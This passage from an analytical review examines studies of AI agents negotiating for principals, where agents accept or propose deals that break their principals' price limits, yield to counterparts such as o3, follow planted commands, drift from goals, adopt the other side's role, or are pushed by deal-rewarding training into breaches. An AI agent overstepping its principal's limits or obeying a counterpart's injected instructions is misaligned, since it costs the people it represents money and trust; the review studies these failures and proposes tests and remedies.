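An agent may take the shortcut of assuming that all 40 units will sell, which gives a revenue of $2,400. It will then approve any payment up to $2,400, although its real limit is $2,160.63. If it pays $2,300, for instance, it will expect to make $100 but will lose $139.37 on average. The agent could recall the rule and compare the figures correctly, and still break its limit because its revenue estimate was wrong.

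But the shortcut doesn't fully explain this contract. A payment of $2,400 for 40 units is $60 each, the same as the retail price. The buyer would break even only if all 40 units sold, and would lose money if demand fell short, which happens about half the time. No level of demand would give it the "small profit margin" it described. The buyer probably never did the calculation.

Liang and Xu's other example requires no statistics. A seller's agent proposed 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this would cover its costs. Each unit cost $30, so the total cost was $1,350 and the agent lost $450. It could have caught the mistake by comparing the price of $20 a unit with the $30 cost.

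In both examples, the losing side proposed the contract itself, but the rule in the prompt mentions only accepting. An agent could obey that rule and still offer a ruinous price, although doing so would go against its instruction to maximize profit. A limit written into a prompt should therefore cover offers as well as acceptances. The other side won't correct the omission, because a seller that stands to make $1,200 has good reason to accept.

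### Miscalculation or disobedience?

Liang and Xu attribute 109 of the 138 losses, or 79%, to revenue miscalculation and the other 29 to cost miscalculation. The 109 are all the cases in which the buyer lost money and the 29 are all those in which the seller did, so the labels identify who lost money but not why. The researchers write that an agent might have miscalculated, failed to check the result or ignored the rule. GPT-4o-mini accounts for 74 of the 109, so the 79% mostly reflects one model's losses.

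The gap between GPT-4o-mini's two roles is better evidence of miscalculation. It lost money in 33.9% of its deals as the buyer and 2.3% as the seller. The rule had the same wording in both roles, but the seller could apply it with one multiplication, while the buyer had to calculate an average over uncertain demand. A model that tended to ignore the rule would probably do so in both roles. The comparison isn't perfect, because these deals favored the seller on average, which left the buyer closer to its limit.

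Qwen2.5-14B doesn't fit this pattern, because its sellers failed the easy check exactly as often as its buyers failed the hard one. The difficulty of the calculation can't explain that. It seems more likely that the model often didn't check at all.

Liang and Xu also raised the retail price from $60 to $120 while leaving the production cost at $30. GPT-4o-mini's loss-making deals fell from 36.2% to 11.8%. The formula was no easier, but the agents had far more room for error. For a 40-unit contract with low demand, the range of payments that suits both sides grows from about $960 to about $3,120, so even a carelessly chosen price is more likely to fall inside it. A principal may therefore see few breaches because the limit is generous, not because the agent is careful.

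The results don't support the idea that agents accepted losses because they were in a hurry, although the prompt told them that profit loses value with every round. In the mildest setting, where profit lost 10% of its value a round for both sides, 54% of GPT-4o-mini's deals made a loss, compared with about 31% across the three harsher settings. When the researchers removed every mention of profit losing value over time, 42% of deals still made a loss. The mildest setting and the version with no mention of delay each had only about 50 deals.

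An agent could also simply disobey, calculating a loss and agreeing to it anyway. Neither published example looks like that, but the reply format suggests that the agents wrote their reasoning after committing to a price. If they did, their explanations are weak evidence of how they chose it.

The cause matters when choosing a remedy, though Liang and Xu argue that it makes no practical difference because the principal ends up with a forbidden contract either way. The financial loss is the same, but an agent that can't work out its expected revenue needs a calculator, or software that displays the profit on each offer. Neither would much help an agent that sees the loss and accepts it.

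### GPT-4o-mini with a number instead of a formula

GPT-4o-mini appears in all three of the largest tests of price limits, and its results differ greatly between them. The table gives every rate as a share of negotiations attempted, which lowers GPT-4o-mini's buyer rate in the supply study from 33.9% to 30.8%.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liang and Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | One dollar figure | One dollar figure | A formula |
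| Subject of the deal | Price | Price | Quantity and total payment |
| Counterpart | Nine models | A script | A copy of itself |
| Breaches as buyer (%) | 0.36 | 0 | 30.8 |
| Breaches as seller (%) | 1.79 | 0 | 2.1 |

As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini broke its limit about 85 times as often when it had to calculate the limit as when it was given the number. As a seller, it broke its limit at similar rates in the first and third studies, and the check was simple in both. We would expect this if the valuation step caused most of the breaches.

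The three studies also differ in ways unrelated to calculation. Zhang and colleagues wrote the test for accepting an offer into their prompt as an inequality between the offer and the limit, and set the temperature to 0. Liang and Xu included only a single line on negative profit in their prompt and used a temperature of 1.0.

GPT-4o-mini's willingness to make deals also differed between studies. It was overly cautious in TERMS-Bench, so it had few chances to breach its limits, and Zhu and colleagues found that it completed few sales. But in the supply negotiations, it reached agreement 91% of the time.

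In the commercial version of TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini lost money on 32.6% of its deals as a merchant, but it is hard to tell whether this is independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues don't show the prompt, so it isn't clear whether the agent was given its break-even price or had to calculate it. Two of their fixed-rule programs, which can't go past the limit they receive, also lost money on 2.1% of their deals, probably because the limit was a price per unit that left out the fixed overhead. Some of GPT-4o-mini's losses may therefore have been within its limit.

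The comparison makes miscalculation the most likely explanation for GPT-4o-mini as a buyer, but doesn't prove it. A direct test would rerun the supply negotiations with the expected profit shown next to every offer, including any the agent is about to make. The losses would disappear if calculation was the problem and continue if the model was disregarding the rule.

### Zero losses in 720 negotiations

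These failures may be limited to older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. The three flagship models made no loss-making deals in 720 negotiations with copies of themselves, and Liang and Xu conclude that a prompt alone is a sufficient safeguard for the stronger models.

The objection is largely right about this task, but zero failures in a sample is not a failure rate of zero. If each negotiation has a probability *p* of producing a loss, the chance of seeing none in 720 is (1 − *p*)<sup>720</sup>. The highest rate that the result doesn't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

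(1 − *p*)<sup>720</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/720</sup> ≈ 0.0042

The true rate could therefore be as high as 0.42%. For a single flagship, with only 240 negotiations, the upper bound is about 1.2%. These bounds assume that the negotiations are independent and that future ones will resemble them. The 720 negotiations repeat the same 16 conditions, so they are less varied than 720 distinct negotiations would be.

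Flagship models did fail when they negotiated with other providers' models. Three of those 1,440 deals lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three, twice against GPT-5.2 and once against Gemini-3-Pro. Liang and Xu attribute this to its weakness as a seller. Qwen3-Max sold to other providers' models 480 times, so the rate was about 0.6%. At that rate, 240 negotiations would produce no losses about 22% of the time. Its lack of losses against itself is therefore compatible with its failures against other models.

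Whether a rate like this matters depends on the size of the possible loss. A firm that signs 10,000 such contracts a year would have about 42 loss-making ones at the 0.42% upper bound. If each lost as much as the $239 contract, the firm would lose about $10,000 on purchases worth roughly $24 million at the study's average terms. Most firms could accept that, but they would be less willing to accept the same rate if one misjudged contract could cost several million dollars.

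Cheap models also remain attractive for this kind of work. Zhu and colleagues expect consumers to use small models that run on their own devices, while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. A principal whose shopping app runs on a smaller model doesn't get the reliability of a flagship model.

The supply contract was also unusually easy to value, because the prompt gave the agent the retail price, the production cost, the distribution of demand and the formula that connects them. An agent buying for a real shop might have to estimate demand from last year's sales, find the shipping charge in an attachment, and decide what a promise to take back unsold stock is worth. The flagships' record shows that they can apply a formula they have been given, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would find the right one.

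## How a counterpart pushes an agent past its limit

An agent may keep to its limit against one counterpart and break it against another, even with the same model, prompt and product. If so, a breach rate measured against one counterpart is a poor guide to the agent's behavior against another. The supply contracts offer weak evidence of this. Qwen3-Max made loss-making deals when it sold to other providers' models but not when it sold to itself, though there were only three such deals.

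A proper test keeps the agent, the limit and the product the same and changes only the counterpart. Bergemann and colleagues ran one in April 2026 with five models from 2025: GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro from Google, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from every model, including itself, which gives 25 pairings. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 200 of which were no-deal cases, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

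### The rules of the tournament

The seller's agent posted an asking price, the buyer's agent replied, and they took turns for up to ten rounds. Either agent could look up the product's highest and lowest past prices. A price became binding only through the offer tool, so every breach was a deal that one agent formally accepted.

The prompt was much more explicit than a typical "do not exceed this budget". A section titled "Critical Rule: Constraint Compliance" prohibited any deal with a negative payoff and set out a checking procedure (identify, recall, calculate, decide). Agents also had to work out their payoff before using the tools. The same prompt included instructions on how to bargain, including the use of "pressure tactics", so every agent was told both to push the other side and to hold its own limit.

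The researchers drew the seller's limit at random from between 60% and 90% of the lowest past price. They drew the buyer's from a wider range, from 40% of the lowest past price to slightly above the highest. For a camera that has sold for $820 to $1,100, the seller's limit would be between $492 and $738, and the buyer's between $328 and $1,128. A no-deal case arises when the buyer's budget is below the seller's limit, such as a budget of $480 against a limit of $600.

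With limits drawn this way, the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum for the camera are about $150 apart on average in no-deal cases. A seller that gives in to a buyer who stays within budget therefore usually sells far below its limit, and it also sells for less than the camera has ever cost.

### Nearly all the breaches were against o3

When a deal was possible, each model broke its limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When no deal was possible, each model broke its limit in at most 0.4% of its negotiations as a buyer, but the rate for sellers was as high as 2.3%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models have "a systematic difficulty with the seller role".

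The results for individual pairings suggest something else. Converted from percentages into counts, the sellers' breaches in no-deal cases were as follows.

| Seller's agent | Breaches facing o3 (200 cases) | Breaches facing the other four buyers (800 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 19 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of the no-deal cases with o3 as the buyer, and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so in 9.5%. Neither did so against any other buyer, including copies of themselves. If the buyer had made no difference, each of GPT-4.1's 23 breaches would have had a one-in-five chance of being against o3, and the chance that all 23 were would be less than one in a quadrillion. Miscalculation can't easily explain this either, because the arithmetic is the same whoever makes the offer.

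So the sellers broke their limits mostly against one buyer, o3. Buyers broke their limits only eight times in the no-deal cases, and six of those breaches were against o3 as the seller. The seller's role doesn't seem to be harder for o3 itself, which broke its limit once as a buyer and never as a seller in the no-deal cases.

The effect disappears where a deal was possible. Sellers broke their limits 19 times in those 10,000 negotiations, and o3 was the buyer in only four of those 19, about its proportional share. When a deal is possible, a seller under pressure can usually cut its price without going below its limit. When no deal is possible and the buyer keeps to its budget, the seller can only refuse or break its own limit.

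A principal who tested GPT-4.1 as a seller against the other four models would have found no breaches in 800 no-deal cases and had no warning of the 11.5%.

### What did o3 do differently?

Bergemann and colleagues attribute these breaches to o3's aggressive anchoring, meaning an extreme opening price that pulls the rest of the negotiation toward it. But nearly all the breaches came when o3 was buying, and its opening offers as a buyer were ordinary. Its opening prices were extreme only when it was selling, at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models.

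| Buyer's agent | Cut from the asking price in its first offer (%) | Remaining room given up per round (%) | Average rounds | Seller breaches in 1,000 no-deal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39 | 47 | 6.50 | 50 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 40 | 51 | 7.07 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 | 52 | 6.65 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 53 | 6.07 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 37 | 67 | 5.72 | 0 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro opened slightly lower than o3 and bargained for longer, yet no seller broke its own limit when negotiating with Gemini. The o3 model conceded most slowly, but the difference between 47% and 51% looks too small to explain why sellers broke their limits 50 times against o3 and never against Gemini.

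The three measures of behavior come from negotiations in which a deal was possible, and o3 may act differently when its budget is far too low for one. For instance, it may stay until the last round, giving the seller more chances to make a mistake than a buyer that leaves early would. It may also write more persuasive messages.

The counterpart may also offer extras. The prompt encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles, although the payoff counted only the price. A seller that took $470 for the camera plus a promise of repeat business would have broken its limit by the researchers' definition, though it may have treated the exchange as fair.

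The tournament can't show which of these behaviors mattered, because one model showed all of them. It also doesn't support the researchers' suggestion that weaker sellers gave in while stronger ones resisted. DeepSeek-V3 ranked last of the five as a seller but broke its limit against o3 only once, while Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked second and broke its limit seven times.

### The counterpart's words sit beside the limit

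One explanation is that the counterpart's arguments compete with the principal's instructions, since the model reads both in the same context window. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by source. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a set of training tasks, ranks the system prompt and developer messages above user messages, and user messages above tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. A counterpart isn't the principal, so the model should give its demands no weight.

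Models do not reliably follow the ranking of instructions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes earlier tests in which performance dropped sharply when instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. In another test, models responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a simulated stock market a system prompt to maximize profit, followed immediately by a directly contradictory user message to minimize emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the user.

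These tests all involve conflicting instructions, but haggling is often subtler. A buyer who says "I have $480 and can collect it today" isn't telling the seller's agent to do anything. The agent should consider this useful information about the buyer, but it shouldn't change its limit in response. Training a model to ignore rival commands may not help much with a reasonable-sounding argument.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested this kind of pressure on 17 open-weight models that acted for a simulated principal in matters such as refunds, bills and private sales. Each situation had seven versions that differed only in the counterpart's tactics. In four of them, the counterpart made offers by the same rule as a cooperative one and changed only its wording.

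| Tactic | What changed | Change in breach rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | Wording | +16 |
| Requests for private facts | Wording | +4 |
| False urgency | Wording | +1 |
| False claims of authority | Wording | 0 |
| Very low offers and slow concessions | Offers | +6 |
| Stonewalling | Offers | +3 |

The figures for urgency, authority and stonewalling are small enough to be due to chance. The breaches Liu counted include leaks of private information and missing approvals as well as deals beyond the price limit, so the table is only indirect evidence about price. Still, low offers led to more breaches than an invented deadline did. The counterpart's messages came from templates, whereas a model like o3 can fit its arguments to what the agent has just written.

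### Do instructions fade over many rounds?

A limit stated at the start may also lose influence as the conversation grows. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the initial prompt is about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and each round adds about 1,100, so after ten rounds the prompt is less than a fifth of what the model reads.

Models get worse at following instructions in long conversations, though the decline is often modest. In *SEQUOR* (2026), which tests 50-turn conversations, adherence fell steadily even when the model had only one instruction to follow, and it fell by up to 12% in several settings. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that adherence under pressure leveled off after the second turn. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) reported a much larger average drop of 39%, but this result is less relevant because the models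 received their task in pieces, whereas a negotiating agent usually has its limit from the start.

The content of a conversation may matter more than its length. *IHDec* (2026) reports that models followed the system prompt least when both an earlier and a current user message contradicted it. When a buyer offers $450, then $460, then $470 to a seller with a $600 minimum, each offer contradicts the seller's instructions.

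The agent's own earlier moves can also mislead it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that every agent it tested drifted from its assigned goal to some degree. It linked the drift to a growing tendency to continue existing patterns as the context gets longer. Menon and colleagues reran the stock-market test with newer models and the older GPT-4o-mini. The newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly through 30 steps of pressure, but GPT-4o-mini did not. When the newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini run that had already drifted, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

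A seller's concessions could form such a pattern. Suppose its agent opens at $1,200 with a limit of $600 and drops its price by $150 each time. The fourth concession brings it to its limit, and a fifth takes it to $450. An agent that instead gives up half the remaining distance to its limit each time goes to $900, $750 and $675, and never drops below $600. This may be why o3, which gave up more of its remaining room per round than any other seller, went below its limit in only one of its 3,000 negotiations as a seller. Nobody has checked whether the breaches by GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash followed a run of equal concessions, though this would be easy to do from the offer records.

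The length of the negotiation is a poor explanation for the tournament results, since Gemini-2.5-Pro kept sellers talking longer than o3 did.

A more serious practical problem arises when the principal changes the limit partway through a negotiation. In 30% of Liu's situations, the simulated principal tightened the limit at the third turn. Of the agreements that agents reached after that, 13% met the old limit but not the new one, even though both were in the conversation.

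### Taking the other side's part

Agents sometimes lose track of whom they represent. In the main example in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a customer's agent booking a hotel room begins to talk like the hotel and proposes a package, which the hotel's agent accepts. Researchers at Salesforce call this "echoing". An agent that has adopted the seller's point of view could exceed its principal's limits because it may start to judge offers by how much they benefit the seller.

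The study covered more than 2,500 conversations, mainly about car sales, hotel bookings and supply contracts. GPT-4o checked those that ended in a transaction for echoing, and its judgments matched human ones about 91% of the time. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. Reasoning helped only a little (32.8% with it, 37.7% without), and even an explicit instruction to represent only the customer's interests didn't eliminate echoing.

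Echoing is a real failure, but it matches the tournament's results poorly. Customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents, but sellers broke their limits more often in the tournament. Gemini-2.5-Flash does fit, with echoing rates of 64% to 73%, but GPT-4.1 echoed in only 5% to 13% of conversations and still had the most breaches against o3. Echoing also began at turn 7.6 on average, around when many tournament negotiations ended.

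The tournament's tools may also have protected the agents from role slippage, because every command required an agent to identify itself as "buyer" or "seller". Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9% with a similar remedy, a reply format in which the agent states its role each time. Role slippage is therefore a more plausible explanation for exceeded limits in free-text negotiations, such as those in Zhu and colleagues' study, than in this tournament.

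### Training agents to close deals

A model might also give in because its training rewarded agreement. In a second experiment, Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to negotiate, and found direct evidence that this can happen.

The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a score for each negotiation:

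*R* = 0.5*F* + 0.5*E* + 0.5*C* + *U*

Here *F* is the share of messages with a correctly formatted command, *E* is the share of those commands that ran without error, and *C* measures consistency, such as not accepting a worse deal than one the agent has already rejected. *U* is the agent's share of the surplus if it makes a deal within its limit, and zero if it makes no deal or the deal breaks its limit.

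Suppose the trainee is selling the camera with a limit of $600 and gets full marks for *F*, *E* and *C*, which are worth 1.5 points in total. If the buyer can pay $800, a sale at $720 earns another 0.6, for a score of 2.1, while walking away earns 1.5. If the buyer can pay only $480, walking away is the right choice, but it earns 1.5, the same as a sale at $470.

The training method had the model negotiate each case eight times, and it reinforced what the model did in the attempts that scored above average:

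advantage = (*R* − average *R*) / (standard deviation of *R* + 0.0001)

If four of the eight attempts sell at $720 and four walk away, the sales have an advantage of about +1 and the refusals about −1, so training makes the model more likely to close. In the no-deal case, all eight attempts score 1.5 and have an advantage of zero, so training on them doesn't teach the model when to refuse. The model's input doesn't show which kind of case it is in, so the stronger tendency to close carries over to no-deal cases.

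The smaller model's breach rates as a seller follow this logic. The table shows how often it broke its limit against each counterpart, as a share of 400 no-deal cases.

| Stage of training | Against GPT-4.1 (%) | Against o3-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| After imitation | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After training on the score | 4.00 | 6.50 |

Against o3-mini, a counterpart not used in training, the model went from one breach after imitation training to 26 after training on the score. That increase is far too large to be due to chance, although the difference between 26 and the original 16 might be.

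Training Qwen3-14B on the same score raised the share of possible deals it closed as a seller against GPT-4.1 from 49% to 99%, but its breach rate as a seller in no-deal cases never rose above 0.25%. Rewarding an agent for closing deals can therefore lead it to breach its limit, but does not always do so. The difference may be due to model size or to the training method, which adjusted all of the smaller model's parameters but under 1% of the larger one's.

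Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, got a similar result without rewarding deals. They gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as possible while another agent asked for some of it. After they trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant did the persuading and almost never refused anything, the share it gave away rose from 12% to 84%. Training can also build resistance. The share a smaller model gave away fell from 95% to 1% after it learned from two agents that never lost.

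Both results matter to a firm that trains its own sales agent, because closing more deals is an obvious thing to reward. Bergemann and colleagues suggest an explicit penalty for breaking the limit. In the camera example, a one-point penalty would reduce the reward for the $470 sale to 0.5, compared with 1.5 for walking away, which would give the model a difference to learn from.

Neither experiment shows why GPT-4.1 gave in to o3, because whether or how OpenAI rewarded GPT-4.1 for negotiating is unknown. If GPT-4.1 had a general tendency to push for a deal, it would also breach its limit against every other buyer that held firm, unless o3 did something extra to trigger that tendency.

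### Which side matters more?

Sadab and colleagues' main experiment is the best evidence against blaming the counterpart. They had 15 agents play the $100 game in both roles, 1,049 games in total, and measured how much each side contributed to the variation in the amount given away. The agent holding the money accounted for 47% of the variation and the agent asking for it 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

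The same calculation can be roughly applied to the sellers' breach rates in the tournament's 25 pairings. The buyer accounts for about 46% of the variation, the seller for 9%, and the particular combination for 45%. The counterpart mattered far more here, but the estimate is based on five models, and o3 accounts for almost all of the buyer's share. The large share for combinations means that a breach usually took both a buyer that pushed and a seller that yielded.

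Differences between the games could explain such different answers. An agent holding $100 could give some away if it judged that reasonable, so a gift broke no limit. The agents asking for money could use only words, whereas buyers in the tournament could also differ in what they offered and how long they held out.

In the $100 game, the wording of the appeal made almost no difference to how much agents gave. Half of the appeals were for one identifiable person and half were for a group in crisis. The asking agents wrote quite differently in the two versions but collected 19.8% and 22.0% of the money, a difference small enough to be chance. The agents that lost least were mostly those that refused the opening request. When the first gift was $5 or less, the agent went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when it was more than $50.

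### Separating the words from the offers

When Liang and Xu reran their supply negotiations with numbers only, the buyers' average share of the surplus hardly changed (53.5% with messages and 54.8% without). But GPT-4o-mini's buyers got 40% with messages and 64% without, which suggests that the seller's arguments had been costing them money. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 suited both sides, removing the messages changed the median prices for selling agents by $500 at most. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

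This evidence suggests that a counterpart's price offers push agents past their limits more than its messages do, except perhaps with weaker models. But both comparisons of negotiations with and without messages covered cases where a deal was possible, while o3's effect on sellers appeared only where no deal was possible.

A better experiment would take GPT-4.1 as the seller, with its original prompt, and the same 200 no-deal listings. Software would replay the offers that o3 made for each listing in the tournament, in the same order, whatever the seller replied. If the recorded offers ran out, it would repeat the last one. Each listing would then have three versions:

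1. The buyer sends only its offers.
2. The buyer adds a plain sentence to each offer, such as "I offer $450."
3. The buyer adds a message in which o3 tries to persuade the seller to accept that offer.

The second version is needed because the seller might find a silent buyer odd, or might be affected by any text at all. The messages in the third version could not mention other prices or promise extras, since those would change the offer itself. Zhang and colleagues already keep prices and wording separate in TERMS-Bench, but they show the agent its gain or loss on each offer. This experiment would not, because seeing this might prevent the breaches the experiment is meant to explain.

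If persuasion raised the breach rate from 5% to 11.5%, about 280 negotiations per version would detect the difference four times out of five. Running each listing twice would give 400 per version. The researchers could then pair o3's messages with Gemini-2.5-Pro's offers, and the reverse, to find out whether the messages or the offers are enough on their own.

Rewriting incoming text in neutral language might protect a seller's agent if GPT-4.1 gave in only when it received o3's messages. No filter on the counterpart's language would help if GPT-4.1 gave in just as often when it received only numbers, because the cause would then be low offers and persistence.

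## How losses change with the capability gap

The buyer that most often drove sellers below their limits, o3, was also the best bargainer in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. This suggests that the principal with the weaker model loses more as the capability gap (the difference in strength between the two sides' models) widens. The losses could come from worse prices within the principal's limit or from more frequent deals beyond it. The evidence is fairly good for worse prices but much weaker for more frequent breaches.

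### Which model is stronger?

A model's strength can mean its size, its place in the maker's product range or its results in negotiation, and these often rank models differently. Zhu and colleagues combined discounts and profits into one bargaining score, which had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.53 with the number of parameters. GPT-3.5 is large but old, and the researchers had to use an estimate for GPT-4o-mini's size.

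Negotiation results also depend on the measure used. In the same study, o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and conceded very little as a seller, but it closed fewer sales than average. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the most profit.

A model's price is also a poor guide to how well it bargains. At the time of the tournament, DeepSeek-V3 cost about a seventh as much per token as GPT-4.1. DeepSeek-V3 captured slightly more of the surplus as a buyer (35% against 34%) and less as a seller (50% against 58%). A principal choosing between the two would need to know whether the agent will be buying or selling.

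### Weak agents against DeepSeek-R1

To measure the gap in dollars, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared 39 deals that all seven pairings completed, with DeepSeek-R1 buying from itself as the baseline.

Some of the published percentages don't match the dollar figures beside them, so the table includes recomputed percentages. The last column is calculated from the average discount, which counts a phone and a house equally despite the difference in price.

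| Buyer | Seller | Average price ($) | Published change (%) | Recomputed change (%) | Change with equal weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,423,090 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,452,699 | +2.09 | +2.08 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,454,633 | +2.09 | +2.22 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,438,834 | +1.10 | +1.11 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 1,221,980 | −14.13 | −14.13 | −12.0 |
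| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,314,796 | −7.62 | −7.61 | −7.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 1,325,570 | −6.94 | −6.85 | −5.5 |

The corrections are small. The largest is for Qwen2.5-7B as a buyer. Its published figure is identical to GPT-3.5's even though it paid more, which looks like a copying error. Weak buyers paid about 1% to 2% more than the baseline, and weak sellers received 7% to 14% less.

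The weighting affects some models more than others. The average price is $1.4 million, so real estate dominates the dollar figures. A $100 discount on one phone would change the average over 39 deals by less than $3. GPT-3.5 overpays by 3.3% with equal weights instead of 2.1%, so the dollar averages understate what a weak agent costs people who buy ordinary goods.

Weak buyers lost less than weak sellers partly because they had less to lose. When DeepSeek-R1 sold to itself, the average discount was 6.1% off retail, so even a buyer that paid full retail would have lost only 6.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 lost about half that as a buyer. A weak seller can lose much more, and GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 an average discount of 17.4%.

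### From revenue to profit

Zhu and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's principal "earns 14.13% less" as a seller, but the figure is the fall in the price, which is revenue. Since the seller's cost doesn't change, the proportional fall in profit is larger:

fall in profit = fall in price / profit margin

where the margin is the original profit as a share of the original price.

The Toyota Camry in their collection has a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. At DeepSeek-R1's average discount it would sell for about $25,350, a profit of $3,750. At GPT-3.5's average discount it would sell for about $22,310, a profit of $715. That price is 12% lower than DeepSeek-R1's, but the profit is 81% lower. For the camera, which retails for $1,000 and costs the seller $600, the profit at GPT-3.5's discount is only a third lower than at DeepSeek-R1's. The loss therefore depends heavily on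 the margin, and a weak agent would cut a car dealer's profit by a much larger percentage than that of a shop with a large markup.

Total profits differed even more. DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much as GPT-3.5, and GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much. GPT-3.5 closed many deals, but at thin margins and sometimes below cost.

The 39 deals are also a favorable sample. They are probably 39 of the 250 combinations of product and budget, because DeepSeek-R1 broke its limits too rarely to have closed deals on 39 products at all five budgets. Counting only combinations where every pairing reached a deal excludes sales that some agents failed to close and probably most of the no-deal cases. The comparison therefore measures price losses in fairly easy negotiations and provides almost no evidence about breaches.

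### Is it the gap or the agent?

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a weak selling agent does badly against all buyers, not just stronger ones. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, it gave weak buyers nearly as large a discount as strong ones, and the average varied by only 2.6 percentage points across the nine buyers. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, the discount varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller.

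They conclude that the seller's model matters more than the buyer's. Their measure exaggerates the difference, because it uses the latest price in the seller's messages. A buyer can affect that figure only by getting the seller to change its quote.

Bergemann and colleagues recorded formal offers from both sides, so their tournament is a better test. The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus in each pairing, with the sellers ordered from strongest to weakest.

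| Buyer | From o3 (%) | From Gemini-2.5-Pro (%) | From GPT-4.1 (%) | From Gemini-2.5-Flash (%) | From DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 |

The buyer's share of the range between the seller's lowest acceptable price and the buyer's budget runs from 11.6%, when Gemini-2.5-Flash buys from o3, to 61.8%, when o3 buys from DeepSeek-V3. If the seller of a camera will accept $600 and the buyer can pay $800, Gemini-2.5-Flash would pay about $777 and o3 about $676.

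Facing o3 instead of DeepSeek-V3 cost every buyer between 25 and 30 points, and the strongest buyers lost slightly more than the weakest. If the gap itself did the damage, a tough seller should have hurt weak buyers most. In fact, a simple sum predicts the table well:

buyer's share ≈ 37.1 + buyer's effect + seller's effect

A model's effect on the buyer's share is its average minus the overall average of 37.1%. The effect is −12.8 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash as a buyer and −14.1 points for o3 as a seller. Adding both to the overall average gives 10.2% for that pairing, close to the actual 11.6%. The largest error in the 25 pairings is about four points. By this calculation, the seller's model accounts for 60% of the variation between pairings, the buyer's model for 39%, and the particular combination for less than 2%.

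A principal loses money if its own agent is weak and loses more if the counterpart is strong. The two losses add together, and the price does not suddenly collapse when the gap reaches a certain width. This pattern comes from five models, and the shares cover only deals that kept to both limits.

A principal with a weak buying agent also loses when a good deal fails. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 86% of the possible deals as a buyer, compared with 98% for o3.

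Gemini-2.5-Flash, the weakest buyer, did worst on cheap purchases. When buying from o3, it got 6.0% of the surplus in the fifth of cases with the lowest budgets and 17.5% in the fifth with the highest. The share o3 got as a buyer was about the same in both groups. Bergemann and colleagues think the wider zone of possible agreement on expensive items makes up for poor bargaining.

### A flagship against its smaller sibling

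Liang and Xu tested a capability gap between two models from the same company by pairing GPT-5.2 with the cheaper GPT-5-mini in their simulated supply contracts. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when the roles were reversed.

Both the seller and the buyer changed between those two figures, so the $251 difference isn't simply the cost of a weaker seller. The researchers also ran each model against itself, which makes it possible to change one side at a time:

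| Change | Counterpart | Own profit before ($) | Own profit after ($) |
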